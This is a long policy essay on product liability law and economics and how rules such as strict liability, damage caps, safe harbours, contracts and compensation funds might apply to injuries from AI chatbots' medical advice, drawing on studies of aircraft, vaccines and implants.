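Product liability suits in the federal courts increased sixfold between 1974 and 1989, according to an encyclopedia article by the economist Kip Viscusi. In the middle of that period, many businesses found that liability insurance had become very expensive or unavailable. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, tracks the crisis through insurers' loss ratios, the losses on a set of policies divided by the premiums. For general liability, the ratio had risen above 1.0, so insurers were losing money before they counted investment income. Twelve states passed laws to limit liability costs in 1985, 22 in 1986 and 12 in 1987. From 1986, the ratio settled at around 0.8.

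George Priest, a Yale law professor, blamed the courts in a 1987 article. He argued that broad liability makes every buyer pay for insurance through the product's price, and that this insurance is expensive because it covers pain and suffering and lawyers' fees. As liability grew, low-risk companies found premiums too high for their level of risk and began to insure themselves. The remaining companies were riskier on average, so premiums rose again and more companies dropped out. Eventually insurers could not offer cover at a price anyone would pay, and some products disappeared.

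Priest's critics attributed the rise in premiums to insurers' finances. Insurers invest premiums for years before they pay claims, so when interest rates were high in the early 1980s, they cut premiums to bring in more money to invest. When rates fell, they had to charge more. The economist Ralph Winter added that insurers who had lost capital could not replace it quickly, so they sold less cover at higher prices.

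The timing supports the critics, since liability law had changed over twenty years and premiums jumped in about two. Viscusi reports that loss ratios were higher and more erratic for bodily injury than for property damage, which gives Priest some support. But bodily injury claims also take longer to pay, which makes them more sensitive to interest rates. The improvement in loss ratios after 1986 doesn't settle whether the state reforms worked, because raising premiums lowers a loss ratio by itself.

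Priest's argument may apply better to chatbots than it did to lawnmowers. An insurance pool works when losses are mostly independent, so that customers don't all have large losses in the same year. If hundreds of small medical apps run on one developer's model, a single flaw in the model could injure users of all of them in the same month. An insurer that expected this would charge very high premiums or refuse to cover the apps. The largest developers could cover their own losses, but legislators should check whether insurers will cover start-ups before requiring them to carry insurance.

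Liability insurance costs rose less sharply over the longer run than during the crisis. A later version of Viscusi's encyclopedia article puts general liability insurance costs at $6.4 billion in 1980 and $22 billion in 2001, a 3.4-fold increase. The American economy grew about 3.7-fold over the same years. Neither growth figure is adjusted for inflation.

### Research and new products

In 1993 Viscusi and another economist, Michael Moore, compared liability insurance costs with research spending at large American manufacturers. At low and moderate liability costs, companies that paid more for liability also did more research and introduced more new products. At very high costs the relationship reversed. For the average company in the sample, liability was associated with about 15 percent more research spending relative to sales.

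Economists disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, cite it as evidence that liability encourages innovation on average, because companies look for safer designs. Viscusi himself was later more pessimistic. He notes that industries with rapid technical change had high liability costs relative to sales, which he takes as a sign that courts dislike unfamiliar risks. But he concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate, because a company that launches many new products may hurt more people in new ways and buy more insurance for that reason.

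Where a chatbot company would fall on this curve depends on what one counts as its sales. A leading developer has billions of dollars in revenue, so a few dozen injury awards a year would leave it in the range where liability was associated with more research. But the medical feature in the earlier example brought in only $50 million a year. Damages of $10 million plus $30 million for meritless suits would take 80 percent of that, a far larger share than ordinary manufacturers pay. The developer might respond to liability with more safety research overall and still close the feature. A start-up that sells only a medical chatbot has no other revenue over which to spread the cost.

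Liability can also encourage innovation by making customers want safer products. Galasso and Luo report that, in their 2017 study, patents for medical devices fell significantly in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Doctors who face less liability have less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries. Similarly, a clinic might pay more for a reliable chatbot on its website if the clinic were liable for bad advice. The man with epilepsy would not have this reason to pay more, since he wasn't worried about being sued when he chose his chatbot.

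Lawsuits seem to affect what companies release more than what they invent. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) matches lawsuits against leading device companies with the products those companies launched. Galasso and Luo found that after suits began, both the defendants and other companies selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. Their launches of other kinds of device did not slow, and they kept patenting as before. If AI companies behaved the same way, suits over medical answers would reduce new medical features across the industry without much effect on coding tools.

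Dean Ball argues more broadly in Hyperdimensional that innovative American technologies have very often had limited liability, and he lists Covid vaccines, rocket launches, phone towers and software. Software companies still disclaim liability in their terms of use, which courts stopped makers of physical goods from doing decades ago. The list is suggestive, but medical devices and cars also improved greatly over the same decades, and their makers had no general immunity.

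### How implant makers lost their suppliers

The clearest evidence that liability can stop innovation comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in them and had far more money. At about the same time, a leading maker of silicone breast implants also filed for bankruptcy, and its customers sued the silicone suppliers. Many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers of every kind, including those that made heart valves and pacemakers.

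Galasso and Luo examined all US medical device patents granted from applications filed between 1985 and 1995. They identified implant patents by searching the text, and excluded jaw and breast implants to see the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices.

To check whether weaker demand from patients or implant makers' own fear of lawsuits explained the decline, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced the same customers and courts but could more easily buy polymers abroad. American companies cut back more, so the loss of materials probably caused much of the decline. DuPont and the other suppliers kept patenting polymers at their usual rate, because implants were a small part of their business.

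In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they helped design or make the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices meant a loss of at least $4.1 billion a year. They subtracted nothing for the harm that some of those devices would have done by failing.

Galasso and Luo say this could happen again in AI, because start-ups do much of the innovating and large companies supply them with a general-purpose input. Suppose a developer earns $2 million a year by licensing its model to small medical apps, and expects to pay $6 million a year to people hurt by apps whose makers have gone bankrupt. It would triple its price or cut the apps off, and unlike DuPont it could do so immediately. AI medical advice would then come mainly from the largest developers' own chatbots. The European directive creates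 some of this risk, because an injured person can claim the full amount from either the developer or the app maker.

Yet a developer has much more influence over a wrong answer than DuPont had over a jaw implant. DuPont sold a raw material and left testing to the implant maker. A chatbot's answer about seizure drugs depends heavily on how the developer trained the model, even when a small company puts its own name on the service. If lawmakers copied the 1998 exemption, the company best able to prevent the mistake would lose its incentive to do so. A narrower exemption, only for faults that the app's maker introduced, would protect the supply of models with less harm to safety.

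The supply chain causes another problem when a small state acts alone. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, studied drug companies that sell nationally through local doctors. As Galasso and Luo describe the argument, a company that charges one price everywhere will not raise it because of one small state. If that state moves liability from doctors to the drug company, its doctors face less liability and the drug's price stays the same, so sales of a potentially harmful drug go up. Similarly, a chatbot developer that serves the whole country would hardly change its prices for Rhode Island. If a Rhode Island law also relieved local clinics of liability, they might rely on chatbots more. The developer could avoid this by restricting answers or charging more in that state alone.

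### What happened to small aircraft

Economists have studied liability for small private aircraft closely, partly because the law changed sharply in both directions. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that manufacturers' liability and defence costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Sales of new aircraft fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later, and manufacturers blamed the fall on price increases caused by liability. Cessna stopped making several models.

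Flying did not become noticeably safer in return. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling since 1950, and it fell more slowly after courts adopted strict liability. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) suggest this happened because new aircraft were so expensive that people kept flying old ones, and some bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. They estimate that the ageing fleet alone raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. In this estimate, they attribute the fall in sales to liability, though fuel prices and the recession of the early 1980s probably contributed.

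In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue the maker. A change in liability normally affects both product design and customer behavior, and researchers cannot separate the two effects. But as Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and could not redesign them, so any change in accidents had to come from the owners and pilots.

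The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes the explanation that owners and pilots made modest changes in how much and what kind of flying they did, and retired some older planes.

The pilots had as much to lose as the man with epilepsy, yet removing the maker's liability still made them more careful. This suggests that the prospect of compensation can affect how much care people take even when their lives are at risk. But aircraft owners are unusually aware of liability, because they buy insurance and an injured passenger who can no longer sue the manufacturer may sue them instead. Few people asking a chatbot about side effects would know whether their state had a no-fault statute. The effect on chatbot users is probably smaller, and more likely among businesses that use chatbots to advise others.

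The 1994 law is also no guide to the developer's incentives, because it concerned products whose makers had lost control of them. The nearest equivalent is an open-weight model that someone downloaded years ago and still runs at home. The developer cannot correct that copy, so making the developer pay for its mistakes does not improve it. A cut-off like the one for old aircraft would make sense for such a model, but little sense for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, where one update changes the answers for everybody.

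The finding about ageing fleets also applies less well to chatbots, because companies update them centrally. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users could not keep using it there. The homebuilt aircraft have a closer parallel in AI. If liability leads the main chatbots to refuse questions about medicines, some people will ask a small model with no safeguards or a stranger on a forum, and may get worse advice.

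### Cars and household products

Evidence on more ordinary products is thin. Polinsky and Shavell summarise a study by John Graham that found no detectable effect of liability on American motor vehicle deaths between 1950 and 1988. Graham also traced the history of five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Liability was not necessary for the improvement that followed in any of them, because bad publicity and regulators would eventually have produced it. But Goldberg and Zipursky quote the same study as evidence that liability contributed in most cases and sometimes brought changes sooner.

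Even a short delay matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A carmaker needs years to start selling cars with a new fuel tank, but a chatbot company can add a filter within days of deciding to. Liability that only made the company decide sooner could prevent many injuries, though it would barely change annual accident figures.

Surveys of executives are consistent with Graham's case histories. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews from 1983 in which managers at large companies said product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. The managers also said they knew they should make products safer but could seldom learn how from verdicts. A chat log would be more informative, since it records the exact question the model got wrong.

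A study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd suggests that liability can increase accidental deaths. They compared states that limited damages or reformed product liability with states that did not, and estimated that the reforms prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting motor vehicle deaths. They argue that liability raises the price of things that protect people, such as medicines and safety equipment. The same could be true of chatbots if their medical answers prevent more harm than they cause. But many things affect a state's accidental deaths, and states that pass such reforms may differ from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

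### Why vaccine makers left the market

In the late 1970s, people filed about two suits a year against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. In 1985–87 they filed an average of 217 a year. Polinsky and Shavell, drawing on work by Richard Manning, report that the price rose twentyfold, although the vaccine stayed essentially the same, and that more than a million fewer preschool children received it.

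The U.S. Supreme Court described the withdrawals in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the compensation fund and limiting suits against manufacturers.

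Many of the suits alleged that the vaccine's whooping cough component had caused seizures and permanent brain damage. Later research cast doubt on much of this. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose doctors had blamed their brain disease on vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to a severe epilepsy. That epilepsy begins in the first year of life, when children also get vaccinated. Some families almost certainly mistook a coincidence for a cause, and no improvement in the vaccine would have prevented their claims.

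The medication case has the same difficulty with coincidences and involves the same symptom. A developer can correct wrong answers far more easily than a manufacturer can change a vaccine, which needs new trials and approval. Japan began using a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996. However, no update can prevent harm that only coincides with a chatbot's advice. If courts often make developers pay for such harm, developers have the same reason to leave the market that vaccine makers had.

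A chatbot company would probably keep the product but stop giving the answers that could get it sued. Unlike a developer with a free service, vaccine makers could also pass on their costs by raising prices, because schools required the vaccine and parents or public programmes paid for it.

Even suits that fail can drive a product off the market. Viscusi gives the example of the Copper-7, an intrauterine contraceptive that had sales of about $11 million a year. Its maker, G. D. Searle, spent $1.5 million in a single year on four lawsuits, won all of them, and then stopped selling the device.

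### What it costs to move a dollar

Injured people receive about 46 cents of each dollar that defendants spend on American injury claims, according to an industry survey that Polinsky and Shavell cite. Other estimates are 37 to 42 cents for asbestos claims, about 40 cents for medical malpractice claims and 57 cents for claims in Texas. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that lawyers and administration cost roughly a dollar for each dollar a victim receives.

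They argue that, for a widely sold product, the extra safety and compensation from product liability may be worth less than the lawyers cost. Customers already avoid products with a bad reputation, regulators already set standards, and insurance already pays many medical bills. They assume that courts apply the law correctly, so their argument does not rely on biased juries.

Polinsky and Shavell's figures change the result of the earlier worked example, in which strict liability led the developer to fund project C, a gain of $5 million a year, and to pay $10 million for the ten injuries that remained. In one calculation, they assume that each side spends a third of the harm on litigation. At that rate, suits over the ten injuries would cost about $6.7 million, more than the $5 million gain in safety. Strict liability would still have a net benefit if the two sides together spent less than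 half the damages, which is possible once they no longer argue about carelessness, or if society put enough value on compensating the injured.

Polinsky and Shavell use the same assumption to test whether higher prices usefully warn customers. Let *H* be the expected harm from a product and *λ* the fraction of it that customers overlook. Without liability, customers underestimate the product's true cost by *λH*. With liability, the price covers the harm, but litigation costs make the product seem too expensive by (2 − *λ*)*H*/3. The two errors are equal when *λ* is one half, so liability improves buying decisions only if customers overlook more than half the risk (or imagine it to be more than double). Chatbot users may well overlook that much, but the warning works through the price, so users of a free chatbot would not receive it.

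Goldberg and Zipursky replied that the evidence was far too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. They argued that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, because a plane needs most of its safety features to fly and biology limits how anyone can redesign a vaccine. They also disputed the claim that compensation matters so little. In one of their examples, a man with a broken shoulder settles for $60,000 and keeps $30,000 after his lawyer and insurer take their shares. That is much less than he lost, but it could still matter a great deal to him. Their argument also rests on the principle that someone wrongfully injured by a defective product should be able to hold its maker to account, which cost figures don't address.

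Their most important objection is that the research on cars, aircraft and vaccines examined what happened when courts moved from negligence to liability for defects, not what would happen if injured people could not sue manufacturers at all. This weakens any argument for abolishing liability, but it makes the studies more relevant to a no-fault bill, whose sponsors also propose to go beyond negligence. The studies found little sign that going beyond negligence made products safer.

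Polinsky and Shavell replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010) that they had never proposed abolishing product liability for all widely sold products. They also objected, fairly, that their critics had cited no study showing that product liability reduced accident rates and had not discussed its costs. But Goldberg and Zipursky are right that an effect could exist without showing up in such rough data, and a legislator cannot wait for better data before deciding.

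Chatbots meet only some of the conditions under which Polinsky and Shavell think liability adds little. They are widely sold, and the press readily reports their failures. But users can't easily compare their accuracy on medical questions, and no agency approves a general-purpose chatbot's medical answers the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The case for liability is therefore stronger for chatbots than for prescription drugs. It is stronger still for small medical apps that reporters and regulators ignore, although their makers are the least able to pay damages.

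Polinsky and Shavell are much less sceptical about liability to people who are not customers. A pizza parlour loses business if its food makes diners ill, but not if its delivery drivers run over pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after its tanker the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. The cyclist hit by a driver who had stopped taking his epilepsy drug is in the same position as the pedestrians.

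## Choosing limits on weak claims, or a fund in place of lawsuits

Legislators who adopt a no-fault rule can still try to limit weak claims. The mildest measures are screening suits and reducing awards, which American states have tried in medical malpractice since the 1970s. Stronger measures include shielding companies that meet a standard, letting contracts allocate the risk, and replacing lawsuits with a fund.

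### Filters before trial

More than twenty states require a malpractice plaintiff to file a certificate in which a medical expert supports the claim. In the medication case, a neurologist would certify that stopping the drug probably caused the seizure. This would stop claims that no neurologist will support, but also sound claims by people who cannot afford to hire one, especially those suing without a lawyer. In a 2011 review of malpractice reforms, Allen Kachalia and Michelle Mello found little good evidence that certificates reduce the number or cost of claims. Contingency-fee lawyers already consult an expert before they invest in a case, so for their clients the certificate mostly repeats that check.

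State filters also don't always apply in federal court, where many suits against out-of-state companies end up. In *Berk v. Choy* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Delaware's certificate requirement does not apply there.

Judges could screen out weak claims at less expense by reading the chat log. A statute could require plaintiffs to file the whole conversation with the complaint, and let the judge dismiss the case at once if the chatbot gave no dangerous advice. In the earlier estimate, 748 people had a seizure after asking about their drug, and 646 of them had received a sound answer. The rule would stop those 646 claims without stopping any from the 68 people whom the answers hurt, provided the company had to give users and their families a copy of the conversation promptly. It would not stop claims from the 34 who received a dangerous answer but would have had a seizure anyway.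 Developers would have the same incentive to add safeguards, because they would still pay for every injury their chatbots' answers caused.

A harsher way to limit weak claims is to make the loser pay the winner's legal costs, as Florida did in malpractice cases from 1980 to 1985. Edward Snyder and James Hughes found that plaintiffs dropped more claims under the rule, and that those who persisted won more often at trial and received larger settlements, so the dropped claims were probably weaker on average. Florida's doctors had asked for the rule but later supported its repeal, partly because patients who lost often could not pay. In chatbot cases, the rule would deter a homeowner with a good claim more than someone with no assets who had a chatbot write the complaint.

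A Vermont privacy bill takes a gentler approach, requiring consumers to notify the attorney general and send the company a demand letter before suing, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026). For chatbot injuries, a letter would give the company time to check the chat log and pay a sound claim before either side spent much on lawyers. The bill would also exempt companies with revenue under $25 million from private suits. Copying that exemption would protect small medical apps, which already have the weakest incentive to be careful.

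### Limits on damages

Many states cap damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. A cap makes every affected claim less attractive to a lawyer, regardless of merit, so it can keep a sound claim out of court while letting a weak one through.

A cap on damages for pain and suffering can lead lawyers to refuse strong claims while still accepting weak ones. Suppose, under strict liability, that a retired user has a $1 million claim, including $900,000 for pain and suffering, and an 80 percent chance of proving causation. A younger user has a $5 million claim, including $1 million for pain and suffering and the rest mostly for lost earnings and lifelong care, but only a 10 percent chance of proving causation. A $250,000 cap on pain and suffering reduces the claims to $350,000 and $4.25 million. A lawyer who takes a third would then expect about $93,000 from the retired user's case and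 $142,000 from the younger user's. If each case costs $100,000 to bring, the lawyer would accept only the younger user's.

California's cap fell heavily on people with severe injuries. In a 2004 RAND study, Nicholas Pace and colleagues found that the cap reduced 45 percent of the malpractice awards that plaintiffs won at trial and cut defendants' total liability by 30 percent. It was more likely to reduce awards to families of people who died than awards to people who survived. California has since raised the cap. Courts in Illinois, Georgia and Florida struck down their states' caps as unconstitutional, so anyone drafting a cap has to check the state constitution first.

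Caps also weaken the incentive for safeguards. In the worked example, 50 injuries cost $1 million each, and a strictly liable developer spent least by buying the filter and funding the research. If a cap cut the average award to $600,000, the developer would pay $31 million a year for the filter, the research and the remaining damages, but $30 million if it did nothing, so it would do nothing.

Studies of hospitals disagree about whether this happens. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries gradually rose in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2006. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, using different hospital data, found no decline in quality after caps. Doctors carry insurance and seldom pay damages themselves, which may explain why any effect is hard to detect. A large developer that pays its own damages would probably react more to a cap.

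A much higher cap would address a different problem, the small chance of a very large verdict. In the earlier settlement example, a 2 percent chance of a $150 million verdict made up nearly all of the developer's expected loss. A cap of $20 million on any one award would reduce the expected loss from $3.16 million to $560,000. It would not affect either user's claim above.

Some AI bills set very low limits instead. Law360 describes a Florida bill that would let children and their guardians sue over companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. A lawyer's one-third share of $10,000 will not pay for an expert witness, so the right to sue would mainly help people who suffered many violations or who sue without a lawyer.

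### Safe harbours

A safe harbour blocks both weak and valid claims once the company meets the standard, so its effect on safety depends on what the standard requires. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which the Illinois General Assembly considered, required very little. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed its own protocol before release. The bill set no minimum level of safety.

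The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused through certain weapons or through conduct by the AI that would be a crime if a person did it. So the bill would not have affected the man with epilepsy. It would have given developers near-immunity for the disasters for which the Future of Life Institute wants strict liability.

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove.

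In May, OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to coordinated safety rules, and had been silent on the safe harbor. But the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

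OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). An audit requirement without immunity avoids the main weakness of SB 3444, because a company that passes its audit still has a reason to prevent injuries the auditor did not consider.

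California began with a broad safe harbour and removed nearly all of it before passing SB 813. The first version, from March 2025, would have protected any AI model that held a certificate from a private body at the time of the injury. That would have covered the medication case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) that immunity discourages care and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who seldom agree about liability, both opposed the bill.

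A later version replaced the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. The text that became law on 9 September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), only makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law.

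A drafter who combines a safe harbour with a no-fault rule has to word the safe harbour carefully. A presumption of reasonable care doesn't help a developer under strict liability for harm, because liability doesn't depend on care. A complete defence, however, would remove too much liability. If the certificate required only the filter from the worked example, a certified developer would owe nothing for the 20 remaining injuries and would have no reason to fund the research that could prevent ten of them. Exempting certified developers from punitive damages, while still making them pay compensation, would reduce the risk of enormous verdicts without reducing what injured people recover for medical costs or lost earnings.

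Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would make AI developers immune for errors only when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. Developers would have to publish the model's test results, limitations and governing instructions, and update them within 30 days of finding a serious new fault. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis denies that this is "blanket immunity" and says professionals remain responsible for their advice.

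The man with epilepsy asked the chatbot himself, so the RISE Act would not affect his claim. If his pharmacist had asked it and passed on the answer, the man could sue only the pharmacist, who has a licence and probably insurance. But he would have to prove that the pharmacist was careless. If the pharmacist had reasonably trusted a product with good published results, the man would get no compensation.

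### Waiting for better rules

Kevin Frazier would postpone most of these choices. In AI Frontiers, he argues that norms about AI are still forming and that judges could shape the technology in ways they did not intend. He also says that states lack qualified auditors, that small companies cannot follow dozens of different laws, and that companies may respond with "accountability theatre", producing paperwork instead of safety. He wants Congress to set uniform rules and prevent states from adopting their own.

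Frazier wrote while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Weil replied that such a moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Law360 considered it unclear whether an executive order could override them.

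Waiting does not stop weak claims, because people can already sue. It keeps the negligence rule and leaves judges to decide the open questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product. Frazier concedes that, without federal rules, suits like Megan Garcia's will probably set the law. His argument about unsettled norms is also less convincing for medical advice than for newer uses of AI. Pharmacists, for example, already have a norm about stopping anti-seizure drugs.

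Dean Ball shares Frazier's worries about liability but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues in Hyperdimensional that doing nothing is the riskiest course for AI companies, because judges created most of strict product liability without a legislative vote and could extend it to AI the same way.

### Setting the risk by contract

Ball proposes that AI developers and their business customers divide the risk by contract, and that developers who take part be immune from tort suits. AI systems acting for each side would negotiate the terms in moments, using estimates of each use's risk. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars in cover for routine automation but offer a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and require developers to publish enough test results for customers to judge the risk. Ball does not think the system would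 be suitable for catastrophes.

Contracts could handle weak claims well, since the two sides could agree in advance what counts as a harmful answer, what evidence proves it and how much the developer would owe. They could also preserve developers' reason to add safeguards, because a developer with a safer model could promise more for the same price. In the worked example, a similar promise to ordinary users would cost $1 a year for each of ten million subscribers, enough to cover the ten injuries, at $1 million each, that remain after the filter and the research. But Shavell's analysis suggests that it would be hard to get users who underestimate the risk to value the promise.

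A reader's comment below Ball's essay objects that the main dispute is about injured people who, like the cyclist, have no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include money for third parties, but the developer and its customer would decide the amount, and both would save money by setting it low. A legislature could prevent that by requiring a minimum payment to third parties, but this requirement would itself be a liability rule. The reader adds that what people accept in a contract depends on what the law would give them without one, and that high legal costs are a reason to make suits cheaper for both sides rather than abolish the claims.

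### How compensation funds work

The federal vaccine programme, the main American model for a fund, collects a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. It pays medical costs and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 each for pain and suffering and for a death. It also pays the lawyers of people who lose, if they brought the claim in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Injured people must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer.

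Decisions have been slow even without a jury. Congress gave the special masters 240 days to decide a claim, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. Claims go fastest when the injury is on the programme's table. In 1995 the health department removed lasting seizure disorders from the table for the whooping cough vaccine, after research cast doubt on the link. Families then had to prove causation with experts, much as they would in court. The government now settles many cases without accepting that the vaccine caused the injury.

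A fund can also attract a large number of claims. A separate federal programme for injuries from Covid vaccines and other emergency treatments received about 500 claims in the decade before the pandemic and more than 13,000 afterwards, and it has found few of them eligible. A fund for chatbot injuries could have the same problem, because applying would cost almost nothing and a chatbot could fill in the form.

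The vaccine tax is the same whichever company made the dose, so it gives manufacturers almost no incentive to make a safer vaccine. This is less of a problem for vaccines because regulators test each one before sale. No regulator tests a chatbot's answers that way, so a flat levy could do real damage. Suppose a fund for chatbot injuries divides its costs equally among five developers of the same size. Four have bought the filter and still cause 20 injuries a year each, at $1 million per injury. The fifth is deciding whether to buy it.

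| Fifth developer's safeguards (invented figures, $ million a year) | Its cost under a flat levy | Its cost under a levy based on its own record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 50 |
| Filter | 40 | 40 |
| Filter and research | 43 | 35 |

The filter would prevent 30 injuries, but under the flat levy four fifths of the saving goes to rivals, so the developer does best to buy nothing. This is a worse result than under negligence, where it would have bought the filter. A levy based on each developer's own record leads the developer to choose both the filter and the research, as it would under strict liability. The levy should reflect the full harm even if the fund pays injured people less, because a lower levy would weaken the incentive to prevent injuries, as a cap on damages does.

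### Workers' compensation, New Zealand and nuclear power

Workers' compensation is the largest American test of a levy linked to safety records. From the 1910s, states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and workers gave up the right to sue their employers for negligence or recover damages for pain and suffering. Larger employers pay higher insurance premiums if more of their workers get hurt. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that, without workers' compensation, death rates at work would be roughly a fifth to a third higher. This is the best evidence that a no-fault scheme can improve safety, though it depends on separating the effect of the premiums from other differences between states and industries. Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose after states first adopted such schemes. He thought this was partly because miners who could expect compensation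 took more risks, while mine owners still found it cheaper to compensate for accidents than to prevent them.

Workers' compensation handles a fall from a ladder much better than a disease that may or may not come from work. A seizure after a chatbot's answer is more like the disease, because the answer may or may not have caused it.

New Zealand avoids much of that difficulty by covering nearly all accidental injuries, whoever or whatever caused them. Since 1974 its accident scheme has paid for treatment and up to 80 percent of lost earnings, using levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners as well as general taxes. In return, injured people cannot sue for compensation, though they can still seek punitive damages in rare cases. The scheme would pay the man with epilepsy because he was hurt falling down a staircase, and nobody would need to decide whether the chatbot contributed. But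 nobody would then have a reason to charge the developer, so the scheme would give the developer no incentive to correct the chatbot's answer. The scheme also mostly excludes illness, so a sudden death in epilepsy, such as Bowen Wan's, would probably not be covered.

American law on nuclear accidents combines insurance with a limit on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the operator of each large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their usual defences, including that they were not careless.

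Each operator may have to pay for another's accident, so they have a reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants, and its mutual insurer later tied premiums to the results. This arrangement might suit the disasters that SB 3444 addressed, but it would do little for a man who fell down a staircase, because the damages for his injury would never exceed the first layer of insurance.

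### Whether insurers can price the risk

Both strict liability and funds work better if insurers will cover small companies. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that most existing AI risk sits inside older policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. Excluding this risk protects insurers but leaves businesses without cover for it.

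Insurers have reason to hesitate. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, which adds to the risk of many claims at once. Past losses are also a poor guide when the models change every few months. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers test a system before pricing its coverage. An insurer could ask an app a thousand questions about prescription drugs, have pharmacists mark the answers, and base the premium on the results. The app's maker would then have a reason to improve its answers before anyone was hurt. They think policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and standards, though many of the paper's contributors work for insurers or for firms that advise them.

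No-fault liability should make insurance easier to price. Under negligence, an insurer has to predict how often an app will hurt people and what juries will regard as careless. Under strict liability for harm, it doesn't have to predict what juries will regard as careless, but it still has to predict what they will decide about causation and damages. A fund with fixed payments would also remove most of the uncertainty about damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that no-fault rules, or rules that place all liability on one company, are best suited to using insurers to improve safety.

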